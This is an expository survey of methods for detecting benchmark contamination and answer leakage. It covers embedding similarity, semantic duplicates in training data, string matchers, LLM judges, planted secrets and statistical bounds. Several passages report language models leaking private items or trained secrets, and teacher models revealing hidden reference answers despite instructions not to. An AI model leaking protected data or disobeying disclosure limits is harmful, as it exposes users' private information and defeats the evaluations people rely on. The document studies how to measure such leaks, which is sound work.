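An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on many pairs of texts so that texts with related meanings get more similar lists than unrelated texts do. A list usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have an identifiable meaning.

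"Vienna" and "the Austrian capital" can have similar embeddings because an embedding's entries, unlike those of a TF-IDF list, don't stand for words.

The cosine formula is the same as for TF-IDF. Suppose a very small network produced these embeddings (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Embedding | Length | Cosine with the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed in Vienna in 1815 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 1.00 |
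| It was concluded in the Austrian capital in the year of Waterloo | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 0.96 |
| Simmer the onions for ten minutes | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0.48 |

For the second row, the products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24, and dividing by the product of the two lengths gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The paraphrase that every overlap measure missed now scores close to 1. The onion example doesn't score zero, and with real embeddings too, the score that counts as low depends on the network.

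### Searching a training set for reworded problems

The largest test of this approach compares benchmark problems with training texts rather than model outputs. The measurement problem is much the same, because both comparisons require deciding whether one text reveals the content of another in different words.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. A semantic duplicate is a training text that is worded differently from a test problem but is so similar in substance that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the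 duplicate's solution calls itself on each inner list. A harder problem that includes the test problem also counts as a semantic duplicate.

The researchers embedded a 1 percent sample of the general training data and all the data from the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, about 260 GB of text in total. They computed the cosine similarity between every text and every benchmark problem. For MBPP and CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, they took the 0.1 percent of texts with the highest similarity in each of five training datasets and selected 100 per problem, either the closest or a random sample. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each text-problem pair, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs labelled as duplicates.

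Across 128,408 pairs, the share of duplicates rose with cosine similarity. It was under 1 percent below a similarity of about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. The researchers suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, where the curve is steep, so it would miss some duplicates and flag many pairs that aren't duplicates. A threshold of 0.8 would miss far more duplicates, and 15 to 40 percent of the pairs it flagged would still be false positives.

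Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 closest texts in each dataset, and 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems had one across the datasets combined. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the data and their judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled by hand. But false positives can also inflate a count of problems with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepted 1 percent of non-duplicates, 100 independent checks would produce at least one false duplicate for 63 percent of problems. In the hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent in some categories, and it is unclear how many of these errors the recheck removes.

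This objection doesn't apply to the MBPP result, because about 40 percent of the top 0.1 percent of its matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is more open to it, because only 28.4 percent of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

Word-based filters would have removed very few of the duplicates. GPT-3's 13-gram filter caught 6.09 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10 percent of the MBPP pairs. Seven filters combined, including some that compare program code, caught 10.87 and 0.57 percent. These figures probably understate the share the filters would catch in raw data, since the Olmo team had already filtered the training set and may have removed the easy cases.

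### What training on the duplicates did

A duplicate in the training data matters only if the model learns from it. Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Before this training, the model solved 66.0 percent of MuSR, murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning, and 46.4 percent of MBPP. Afterwards it solved the following percentages, where "seen" means the half whose copies or duplicates it had trained on.

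| Trained on | MuSR, seen | MuSR, unseen | MBPP, seen | MBPP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The unseen half serves as a baseline, because the model may have learned to solve that type of problem but has not been given those particular answers. On MuSR, the two halves improved equally, so there is no sign that the model relied on remembered answers. On MBPP, exact copies produced a gap of 14.2 points between the halves, while semantic duplicates produced a gap of 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. The reworded problems raised the score mostly by teaching the model to solve problems of that kind.

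The training examples also contained reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model. Consistent with this, training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates made little difference, and the most heavily altered versions lowered the score by more than 8 points.

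In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each of 125 problems, into 10,000 training examples. Compared with training on clean data, this raised the scores of three models by 9.9 to 11.4 points on unseen problems and by 13.2 to 16.9 points on seen ones. For Olmo 3, the difference was partly because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth pass through the data.

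It is uncertain how realistic the dose was. The researchers derived it from MBPP, where 40 percent of the top 0.1 percent of matches were duplicates, or four per 10,000 texts. At that rate, about 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates per MBPP problem, but in an appendix the researchers report only tens to one hundred. They may have counted only the duplicates that the search had confirmed.

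### A two-stage filter in use

While building a cybersecurity model, Cisco's developers combined both kinds of comparison to check public training sets for benchmark questions (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*).

The first stage looks for exact copies and shared 8-grams, and flags a benchmark question if more than half its tokens match a training text. The second stage compares embeddings and keeps pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. The developers later raised the lower limit to 0.8 because general discussions of security were causing false positives. They also used an LLM judge to check some of the remaining pairs.

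These are some of the results for Tülu 3, a large public training set. The figures are percentages of each benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | 8-gram overlap | Embedding similarity | Upheld by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.15 | 82.99 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.00 | 100.00 | 46.3 |
| CyberMetric-500 (cybersecurity) | 0.00 | 28.00 | 0.6 |

The judge checked only a subset of the matches, so the gap between the last two columns may overstate the number of false positives. Still, Tülu 3 is unlikely to have contained rephrased versions of 83 percent of GSM8K. Arithmetic word problems resemble one another, and Weerawardhena and colleagues observe that texts about security score high partly because they share a specialised vocabulary. One of their examples has a cosine similarity above 0.75, although the benchmark question is about what security problem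 could arise from comparing two strings with "==" and the training text is about how "==" differs from "===" in JavaScript.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested more directly whether such similar texts reveal anything about the test. They trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to MBPP problems. Accuracy went from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, a change smaller than the standard error. The texts with high cosine similarity were on the right subject, but the model learned little or nothing about the test from them.

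The Cisco filter can also miss real copies. Suppose the protected sentence is "The treaty was signed in Vienna in 1815" and a text contains "The treaty was signed at Vienna in 1815". The protected sentence has only one 8-gram, and the changed word breaks the match, so the first stage finds nothing. The second stage discards pairs with a cosine above 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching has already caught them, so if this pair scores above 0.95, both stages miss it. Removing the upper limit would catch such copies, but the filter would flag some other copies twice.

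Paraphrases below the lower limit pass as well. In the Olmo 3 data, many duplicates had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.7. Cisco used a different embedding model, so those values don't carry over directly, but its report has no count of the paraphrases that fell below 0.75.

### When only the numbers change

The problem "Three boxes hold 17 pens each. How many pens are there?" has the answer 51. Replacing 17 with 19 changes the answer to 57, but an embedding model may well give the two problems almost the same vector because they share a subject and structure. When checking whether a tutor revealed the 51, a high cosine similarity would be a false positive, since a worked example with different numbers is an ordinary way to teach the method. Spiesberger and colleagues would count the same pair as a true positive, because a model that learns to solve one problem can solve the other.

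Embeddings might also fail in the opposite direction. In *VeriMath*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated mathematics questions for Vietnamese schools and checked that they weren't copies of 4,555 existing ones. Their novelty score for a question is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any existing question. They warn that this score may rate a question as novel when it reuses an existing template and changes only the numbers. They recommend having teachers inspect the closest existing questions and also comparing the symbolic templates.

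Nguyen and colleagues did not test this warning, and they report no cosine similarities for pairs that differ only in their numbers. Anyone planning to use embeddings on mathematics can measure these similarities beforehand by changing the numbers in known problems.

Their averages also show why a similarity threshold from one project may be useless in another. Mean novelty was 0.813 for one generating model and 0.787 for the other, so a new question's closest match had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2, even though all the questions came from the same school curriculum. In Cisco's data, most GSM8K questions had a match above 0.75.

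### Finding candidates and deciding on them

Embeddings detect paraphrases clearly better than measures of word overlap do. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared rewritten problems with the originals, the cosine similarity of embeddings in most cases separated duplicates from other pairs better than 2-gram and 3-gram overlap, Jaccard similarity or the ROUGE-L F-score. Cosine similarity works best for selecting pairs to check more carefully, as a calculation with their figures illustrates.

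They trained a classifier to recognise MBPP duplicates. On a test set labelled by the LLM judge, it found 89.3 percent of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the other pairs. If only four in 10,000 texts are duplicates and the classifier is run on all of them, about 5 percent of the texts it flags would be duplicates. Among the top 0.1 percent of texts by cosine similarity, where 40 percent are duplicates, about 99 percent of flagged texts would be duplicates if the error rates stayed the same. The error rates would probably be somewhat higher, because the non-duplicates in that group are harder to tell apart from duplicates.

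Embedding similarity can still miss a short answer in a long reply. An embedding summarises the whole text, so one sentence that gives away the answer may barely change the embedding of a 200-word reply. Embedding each sentence separately helps, but an answer that is only a number, such as 51, has little meaning to compare.

Embedding similarity also misses leaks through length, format or choice of action, but for a different reason. Suppose a tutor answers every request for help with general encouragement, in about 40 words when the correct option is A and about 80 when it is B. A pupil who notices the pattern can read off the answers. Neither reply means anything like "A" or "B", so there is no particular reason to expect its embedding to be close to that of the right option. The different lengths may shift the embeddings slightly, but the pattern only appears when someone compares many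 replies with many answers. The same applies if the tutor uses bullet points for A and a paragraph for B, and a program that strips formatting before computing the embedding would remove even that difference. If the signal is which of two files a program opens first, there may be no text to embed.

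## Answer detectors checked against hand labels and planted secrets

Word overlap and embeddings can narrow the search, but researchers need a string matcher or an LLM judge to determine whether a text reveals the answer. Both make mistakes, which researchers can count only when they know whether the answer was revealed. To establish this, they either have people label a sample of outputs or plant a secret and check whether it appears in the outputs.

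### The first appearance of an answer

*Reasoning that Travels* cut each model's written reasoning into ten segments, gave weaker models a growing share of them, and recorded when those models began to answer correctly. It also had to find where the reasoning stated the correct answer. For problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it used the separate-number rule described earlier. For MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions and the ZebraLogic puzzles, the LLM judge received the segments and the correct answer, then picked the first segment that stated the answer in full. The judge's instructions ruled out solving the problem, giving credit for hints, and combining pieces from separate steps.

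The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand for each of the two benchmarks and agreed with all 100. The 95 percent upper bound on the judge's error rate is therefore 5.8 percent for each benchmark, because a judge with that error rate would make no mistakes in 50 decisions one time in twenty.

The same judge model did worse on a vaguer task, which was to classify helpful pieces of reasoning as either setting out an approach or having already derived something. It agreed with the researchers in only 42 of 50 cases. A judge's accuracy on one question is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

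The judge's perfect score was also partly due to the narrow question it was given. A ZebraLogic answer is a grid of facts, and the judge counted it as leaked only once the reasoning stated the whole grid in one place. Weaker models that had to answer without further reasoning first solved the puzzle before that point in 40.1 percent of cases. On average, 82.8 percent of the grid's facts had appeared when they first succeeded. So a judge can agree with human checkers every time and still report no leak when a reader already has enough information to answer.

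The hand check did not cover the AIME rule, but the weaker models' answers test it indirectly. When these models had to answer immediately, 94.5 percent of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the rule found the number. The other 5.5 percent could be lucky guesses, easy last steps, or leaks that the rule missed, such as a number written out in words. This figure can't be used to detect false positives because a rule that flagged the first segment of every trace would score 100 percent. With Qwen3-4B writing the traces, the share of problems whose answer had appeared rose closely with the weaker models' accuracy, which is better evidence against early false positives.

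When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88.1 percent of their first correct answers on AIME came before the answer appeared in the trace. They would have solved some of these problems alone, since their unaided accuracy ranged from 16 to 46 percent. But much of the help in a trace evidently comes before the answer that the detector is meant to catch.

A detector can also help check whether leaks distort another measurement. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* ranks 12 reasoning models by how well weaker models can finish a problem from part of a trace. A model that states its answer early would rank too high, so the researchers reranked the models after dropping every partial trace in which their detector found the correct answer. The old and new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order, with individual values ranging from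 0.61 to 0.92. The leaks the detector found therefore had only a moderate effect on the ranking. Any leaks it missed stayed in both rankings and made them look more alike, so a high correlation doesn't show that the detector works.

### Two hundred outputs read by people

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that look up stored data and operate other programs. The agents held private items, such as records or document snippets. The researchers counted an exact match when at least one private item appeared in the output after normalisation. They also labelled 200 outputs by hand for whether they revealed anything useful about the private items.

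| Exact match | Label | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | fully informative | 88 |
| no | informative | 12 |
| no | nothing revealed | 100 |

Exact matching found 88 of the 100 disclosures and flagged none of the 100 clean outputs. The 95 percent interval for its recall, the share of real leaks it finds, is about 80 to 93 percent. The researchers attribute the misses to private content that the model had paraphrased, compressed or reformatted.

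The 88 percent recall depends heavily on which agents the outputs came from. Some agents drew on a memory of past interactions, some on a document store and some on a tool. Exact matching found a leak in every attempt with the memory agents, so all 12 misses came from the other two kinds. If 50 of the 88 matches came from memory agents, recall on the rest would be 38 out of 50, or 76 percent. The labelled outputs also weren't a proportional sample, since exact matching found a leak in 44 percent of them, compared with about 81 percent of attempts across the main experiments. Exact matching could have a much lower recall than any of these figures on a tutor that usually gives answers away by rewording them.

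### A matcher with a judge behind it

One remedy is to run a matcher first and pass everything it does not flag to a judge. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) did this with 1,000 dialogues in which a user mentions a phone number, an email address, a Social Security number or a credit card number. After up to six exchanges on other subjects, the model receives a request for the secret. Each dialogue yields three replies, one for each of three wordings of the request.

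For numeric secrets, the matcher deletes everything except digits from both the secret and the reply, then checks whether the reply contains the secret. The judge, a Llama model, receives the secret and the reply and decides whether the reply reveals all of the secret, a substantial part of it, or enough to identify it. The table gives the percentages each method flagged. A dialogue counts as leaking if any of its three replies does. The fuzzy match accepts strings with a similarity of at least 0.85.

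| Model | Dialogues, match | Dialogues, match + judge | Replies, match | Replies, fuzzy match | Replies, match + judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7 | 47.7 | 36.80 | 37.03 | 37.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8 | 38.7 | 25.50 | 26.40 | 26.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.5 | 54.6 | 36.97 | 37.60 | 37.53 |

The judge adds at most 1.1 points. Maldonado Romero concludes that these leaks are mostly direct or nearly direct copies, which is plausible because there are few ways to paraphrase a phone number. An answer such as "Vienna" can leak in many more ways, so a judge would probably add more there.

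It is also unclear how many of the judge's additions are real leaks. Converted to counts, the judge's additions are 68 of the 6,022 replies that the matcher had cleared, or 1.1 percent. A judge that wrongly flagged one clean reply in 90 would add about as many even if it found no leaks. Maldonado Romero reports no formal measure of agreement between the detectors and human readers. The fuzzy match gives similar totals, which is mildly reassuring, but the two methods may have flagged different replies.

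For GPT-OSS-120B, the judge flagged 23 more replies but no more dialogues, because another reply in each of those dialogues had already matched. The dialogue rates therefore don't show the additional replies the judge flagged.

### Errors from cleaning the text

Keeping only the digits is safe for a 16-digit card number, which is very unlikely to turn up by chance, but it would fail badly on short answers. If the reference answer is 51, the hint "divide by 5, then add 1" becomes "51" and is wrongly counted as a leak.

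Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, describe a normalisation error with the opposite effect. They searched for leaked answers in text from web pages using a benchmark's own phrase matcher, which deletes punctuation without leaving a space. The text status="approved" becomes "statusapproved", so a search for "approved" finds nothing. Because quotation marks and equals signs are common in this kind of text, Yang and colleagues describe all their leakage rates as lower bounds. Replacing each mark with a space would fix the problem for words, but not for numbers such as 1.5.

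The researchers recorded questions that the matcher couldn't decide as undecidable, separate from the clean ones. Of the benchmark's 451 questions, 156 need an LLM to grade the answer. Another 69 are multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are one to five characters long, too short to search for reliably. That leaves 226 questions that the matcher could check, about half the benchmark. If the researchers had counted the other half as clean, any leakage rate would have looked about half as high.

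The same study shows how many false positives short answers can cause. The researchers divided the agents' browsing history into 1,889 page visits and searched each one for the answers to the 295 questions that a program can grade. Each visit contained the answers to between 18 and 91 questions. Most of these matches were presumably coincidences, since a single number or letter occurs on many pages. To find informative pages, the researchers kept only the 75 questions whose answer appeared in no more than eight of the roughly 1,000 page visits available for it. Like TF-IDF, this filter favours rare matches.

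### Judges with and without the answer

A judge that has the reference answer can look for it directly, but may also read it into a vague sentence. A judge without it has to work out the answer itself, and may mistake a confident wrong answer for a leak.

Yang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between a matcher that has the answer and a judge that doesn't. Their judge received a question and a page visit and decided whether the page contained the specific information the question asks for. To test whether the selected pages were informative, the researchers had a reader model answer each question with and without the page.

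| Pages | Pairs of page and question | Correct without the page | Correct with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the matcher | 139 | 11.5% | 46.0% |
| Selected by the judge, not by the matcher | 32 | 15.6% | 50.0% |
| Control pages for the judge's test | 42 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

The judge found informative pages that the matcher had passed over, even though only the matcher had the answer. But the judge also missed many: across the whole collection, a word-based filter reduced 277,594 pairs to 841 candidates and the judge confirmed only 42, whereas the matcher selected 266. The sample of 32 is small, and the judge and the reader were the same model, so the judge may have favoured pages that are easy for that model to use.

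The reader's results also suggest that the matcher missed few usable paraphrases. Yang and colleagues had a model summarise the pages, and in 111 cases the matcher no longer found the answer in the summary. If many of these summaries had kept the answer in other words, they should have helped the reader often. They helped in only six cases (5.4 percent), while pages paired with questions at random helped in 9.4 percent.

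The reader failed on 54 percent of the pairs for which the matcher had found the answer on the page. The text was about 27,000 tokens long with the other material, so the researchers planted a unique code in it to test whether length was the problem. The reader recovered the code in all 22 trials and never produced it in 17 trials without it. A conspicuous code is evidently easier to find than a natural answer, so tests with planted strings can make a method look better than it is on real answers.

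### Proving a leak and ruling one out

Planted strings almost eliminate false positives. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained models on invented 16-character secrets and, in most versions, also trained them to refuse requests for these secrets. Their detector removes everything except letters and digits from an output and searches for the complete secret, then decodes any Base64 (a common way of writing data as letters and digits) and searches again. Each character of a secret is one of 32, so a random 16-character string has about a 1 in 10^24 chance of matching.

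Such a detector can still miss leaks, such as a reply with 15 of the 16 characters or one with the secret in lowercase. A canary also tests only whether a model repeats one particular string, so it doesn't detect when one model passes another the substance of an answer in different words. And the detector doesn't show where a secret came from, so Feng and Stiller checked that none of the prompts in their complete test already contained the secret.

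If an output contains the secret, anyone can quickly confirm that the model leaked it. Showing that a model doesn't leak is harder because the claim covers every prompt a user might enter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

Feng and Stiller distinguish finding a leak from certifying a limit on leaks. Let q(p) be the probability that the output for a prompt p is a leak, taken over the model's random sampling. Finding one leak shows that q(p) is above zero for at least one prompt. Certifying a limit of, say, 1 percent means showing that q(p) is at most 0.01 for every permitted prompt. A model can leak and still meet the limit, since a prompt that leaks once in a thousand attempts is within it.

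They prove that deciding whether any leak exists is NP-complete, so a proposed leak is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For models without randomness, certifying that no leak exists is co-NP-complete. If NP and co-NP differ, as is widely believed, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a program could check quickly. Certifying a limit between 0 and 1 on the leak probability of a model with randomness is probably harder still, because even for one prompt it can require counting the random choices that lead to a leak.

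These are worst-case results, and Feng and Stiller also describe restricted kinds of model that can feasibly be certified. A trusted filter can also provide a guarantee by replacing every output that the detector flags with a harmless one. This blocks every leak the detector recognises, however the model behaves, but leaks the detector misses can still get through.

### How much a sample misses

To measure what partial checks miss, Feng and Stiller tested 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model on all 4,096 prompts they had written for each secret. In 30 of the combinations, at least one prompt made the model output the secret.

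They then calculated how often a random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak. If w of the 4,096 prompts leak, this probability is the number of ways to choose 256 prompts from the 4,096 − w that do not, divided by the number of ways to choose 256 from all 4,096. With one leaking prompt it is 1 − 256/4096, or 94 percent, and with seven it is about 64 percent. Thirteen of the 30 leaking combinations had seven or fewer leaking prompts. On average, the sample would have missed every leak in 41 percent of the 30 combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a 95 percent chance of finding it requires testing 3,892 of the 4,096.

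Even the complete check's results depended on how many prompts were processed at once. When the researchers processed the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 combinations changed from clean to leaking. Of the 2,658 cases in which a prompt leaked under either condition, 342 leaked under only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every output exactly.

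### What zero leaks in 300 replies means

Suppose that someone tests a tutoring program on 300 replies and the detector flags none. If a share p of all replies leak and the 300 are an independent random sample, the probability of seeing no leak is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95 percent upper bound on the leak rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would occur less than one time in twenty. A convenient approximation for n clean samples is 3/n.

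| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A program that sends 100,000 replies could therefore still leak in almost 1,000 of them after passing the test with 300. In Feng and Stiller's setting, where the number of prompts is fixed, 256 clean results sampled from 4,096 prompts are still consistent with 46 leaking prompts, or 1.1 percent. The thirteen hardest-to-detect combinations had far fewer leaking prompts than that, so the limit of 46 would have been correct for them even though a clean sample missed every leak.

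The replies also need to be independent. If the 300 replies are ten attempts at each of 30 problems, and whether the program leaks depends almost entirely on the problem, the test is worth little more than 30 independent samples, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent.

The calculation so far assumes that the detector recognises every leak. If it finds only a share r of them, the probability that a reply both leaks and triggers the detector is r × p, and the upper bound on p becomes 1 percent divided by r. The bound is 1.1 percent with the 88 percent recall from Huang and colleagues' labelled outputs, and 2 percent with a recall of 50 percent. For leaks that the detector never recognises, r is zero, so finding no leaks sets no limit on p. For example, a tutor whose reply length depends on the correct option could leak in all 300 replies, and a string matcher would report none.

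## Feedback and hints from a model that holds the solution

A privileged teacher is a model that has access to the reference answer while it guides or trains a student model that does not. Developers give the teacher the answer because a teacher that cannot solve a problem may also misidentify where the student went wrong.

Giving the teacher the answer can help students considerably. In the feedback experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, students had up to ten attempts at each problem. When the teacher had the answer, the share of problems that students solved rose from 19.5 to 46.3 percent on language puzzles and from 36.2 to 40.8 percent on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The answer helped only a little on competition mathematics, and the complete solution helped no more than the answer alone.

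Some of these gains may have come from teachers revealing the answer. A student that reads the answer in a comment can repeat it without correcting its mistake, so its score no longer measures how well it uses feedback. Developers who train a model on such conversations risk teaching it to copy. Cupiał and colleagues gave the teachers no answers in their main experiments, partly because models, especially small ones, tend to reveal them.

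Their audit, described earlier, found leaks in at most 5 percent of teacher replies. The judge saw the solution, the student's attempt and the reply, and flagged replies with confidential information that "trivially helped" the student. But a student that keeps failing reads up to nine replies. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 37 percent (1 − 0.95⁹), enough to account for the whole 27-point gain on the language puzzles. The true figure is probably lower, because 5 percent was the upper limit across all teachers and leaks are likely to cluster on the same problems. Still, we can't conclude from a low leak rate per reply that students improved because the explanations got better.

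### Counting mentions of the hidden program

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,140 Python problems in which models revise their programs in response to feedback. In some conditions, GPT-4o plays an expert programmer who compares the model's program with the reference program and comments on the differences. The prompt forbids GPT-4o to leak the reference program, write corrected code or reveal that it has access to the reference.

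To detect leaks, the researchers searched the feedback for "ground truth code", the prompt's name for the reference program. They describe this phrase as a canary, but the random secrets in the previous section were themselves the protected text, and this phrase only names it. A teacher can therefore use the phrase without revealing any code, or reveal the code without using it.

The table shows how often three feedback models mentioned the reference program and how often they included corrected code. The last column gives the share of problems that GPT-4 solved after one round of each model's feedback. Without feedback, GPT-4 solved 46.0 percent.

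| Feedback model | Mentions the reference program | Includes corrected code | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 0.1% | 67.1% |

Han and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the feedback model partly because of its low rate of mentions, yet its feedback was the most useful. Its comments may simply have been better, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o disclosed more of the solution, but the number of mentions is a poor guide to how much the hidden program helped the reader.

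In one of the paper's example comments, which the researchers present as acceptable, GPT-4o tells the student that its call to a file-compression function is wrong and writes out the correct call with all its arguments. Another comment says that both the student's program and "the expected implementation" set the random seed correctly. This refers to the hidden program, but a search for "ground truth code" would miss it.

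Even the sample feedback in the prompt has this problem. The sample task is to sort a list, and the reference program is one call to Python's built-in `sorted()`. The sample comment never mentions the reference program and contains no corrected program, but it recommends using `sorted()`, so a student who follows this advice will write the reference program.

Phrase lists, which search outputs for expressions such as "the reference answer" or "the ground truth", detect talk about a hidden answer and not its disclosure. Take the treaty question again, with a pupil who has answered "Paris":

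| Feedback | Flagged by a phrase list | Gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer names a different city | yes | no |
| The reference answer is Vienna | yes | yes |
| It was Vienna, not Paris | no | yes |
| Check which city hosted the congress | no | no |

A phrase list is still useful for checking whether a model convincingly imitates a human user, which is what Han and colleagues wanted GPT-4o to do. A simulated user that keeps citing a hidden program is unconvincing, so a 2.5 percent failure rate is meaningful for that purpose.

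### Telling disclosure from skill

Recommending `sorted()` is not necessarily a leak, because any competent Python programmer would suggest it without seeing the reference program. The same goes for the corrected compression call, which a model could know from the function's documentation.

Cupiał and colleagues print a conversation in which a student model had worked out that a grid puzzle's output contains four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but had flipped some copies it should have rotated. The teacher told it exactly how far to rotate the shape for each arm, which determines the whole output grid, and the student then solved the puzzle. The teacher apparently had access to a report on the student's errors but not to the answer, and could have worked out the rule from the puzzle's examples. Someone reading only the teacher's reply could not tell whether it had copied the rule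 or worked it out.

Arbitrary details are better evidence of access to the solution. The comment that Han and colleagues present as a leak is GPT-4o's instruction to the student to rename a class from `EmailHandler` to `EmailRequestHandler` to match the reference program. Unless the task specifies that name, a teacher without access would be unlikely to guess it. Such a detail is an accidental canary, as the misspelling "examble" was for memorised benchmark questions.

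For most feedback, separating disclosure from skill requires a baseline of comments by the same teacher without the reference program. *ConvCodeWorld* includes a condition in which GPT-4o plays a novice who mainly restates error messages. Over ten rounds, novice comments on compiler errors left GPT-4's success rate at 46.0 percent, while expert comments raised it to 89.7 percent. This difference could come from the role as well as from access to the reference program, because the researchers also asked GPT-4o to imitate someone with little expertise.

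### What pass rates can show

Han and colleagues also argue from pass rates that the expert feedback is unlikely to be a direct copy of the solution. They compared the share of problems solved with no feedback, with one round of expert feedback from GPT-4o, and with the reference program itself:

| Model writing the code | No feedback | Expert feedback | Reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.0% | 97.9% |
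| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 68.5% | 79.7% |

(Another table in the paper gives 67.1 and 64.2 percent for expert feedback in what appears to be the same setting.)

If every comment had contained the full program, GPT-4 should have solved about 98 percent of the problems. It solved 70 percent, so most comments probably didn't contain a usable copy. The comparison cannot establish much more than this. Suppose that a share s of the comments contained the whole program, that these worked as well as the program itself, and that all other comments were useless. The pass rate would then be

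46.0 + s × (97.9 − 46.0)

which equals 70.0 when s is 0.46. The result is therefore consistent with complete copies in almost half of the comments. For GPT-4o the same calculation gives 61 percent. Direct inspection found corrected code in only 0.1 percent of GPT-4o's comments, which is much stronger evidence against wholesale copying.

Pass rates are even less informative about partial disclosure. A comment that gives away the one difficult line could raise the pass rate as much as a good explanation would. A student model may also fail to use what it receives. GPT-4o still failed one problem in five after seeing the reference program. A moderate pass rate could therefore mean that the feedback revealed little, or that it revealed a lot and the student used it poorly.

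A higher score after feedback can be misleading, because models may improve just by trying again. Cupiał and colleagues found that students gained 20.7 points on competition mathematics when they had up to ten further tries without feedback. In *ConvCodeWorld*, however, GPT-4 solved no more problems after ten rounds with only compiler messages than on its first attempt, so repeated attempts don't explain its gain with other feedback.

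### Hints that determine the answer without copying it

Developers can give a teacher model only an abstract hint, rather than the solution and an instruction not to reveal it. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a training method described below. For each of 29,434 mathematics problems, a language model that had the reference solution wrote three hints at different levels of abstraction. The instructions for all three prohibited including the final answer.

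One of the problems asks for the correct order of p = 2³⁰⁰⁹, q = 3²⁰⁰⁶ and r = 5¹⁰⁰³. The solution rewrites them as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³, so r < p < q. The teacher received one of these five contexts:

| Context | Average length in tokens | Content for this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 657 | The rewriting, the comparison of 5, 8 and 9, and the answer |
| Strategy | 39 | Use the power-of-a-power rule to give all terms the same exponent, then compare the bases |
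| Framing | 25 | Put the terms in a common form so that only one feature differs |
| Category | 18 | Elementary algebra, ordering exponential terms |
| Answer only | 7 | The correct option |

Tian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage in the hints. In direct leakage, the hint states the final value, expression or option. In answer-equivalent leakage, the hint states a conclusion that determines the answer, so the reader no longer has to work through the intended solution. For the problem above, "with equal exponents, q has the largest base and r the smallest" would be answer-equivalent, because it determines the order without stating it.

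The researchers first searched the text of all the hints for the answers and found no matches. They then had an LLM judge examine the hints for 1,200 of the problems. They also repeated the procedure with hints written by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one that wrote the main set. The judge found the following numbers of leaks in each group of 1,200 hints.

| Hint | Direct, both models | Answer-equivalent, large model | Answer-equivalent, small model |
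|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0 | 17 (1.42%) | 50 (4.17%) |
| Framing | 0 | 4 (0.33%) | 31 (2.58%) |
| Category | 0 | 1 (0.08%) | 2 (0.17%) |

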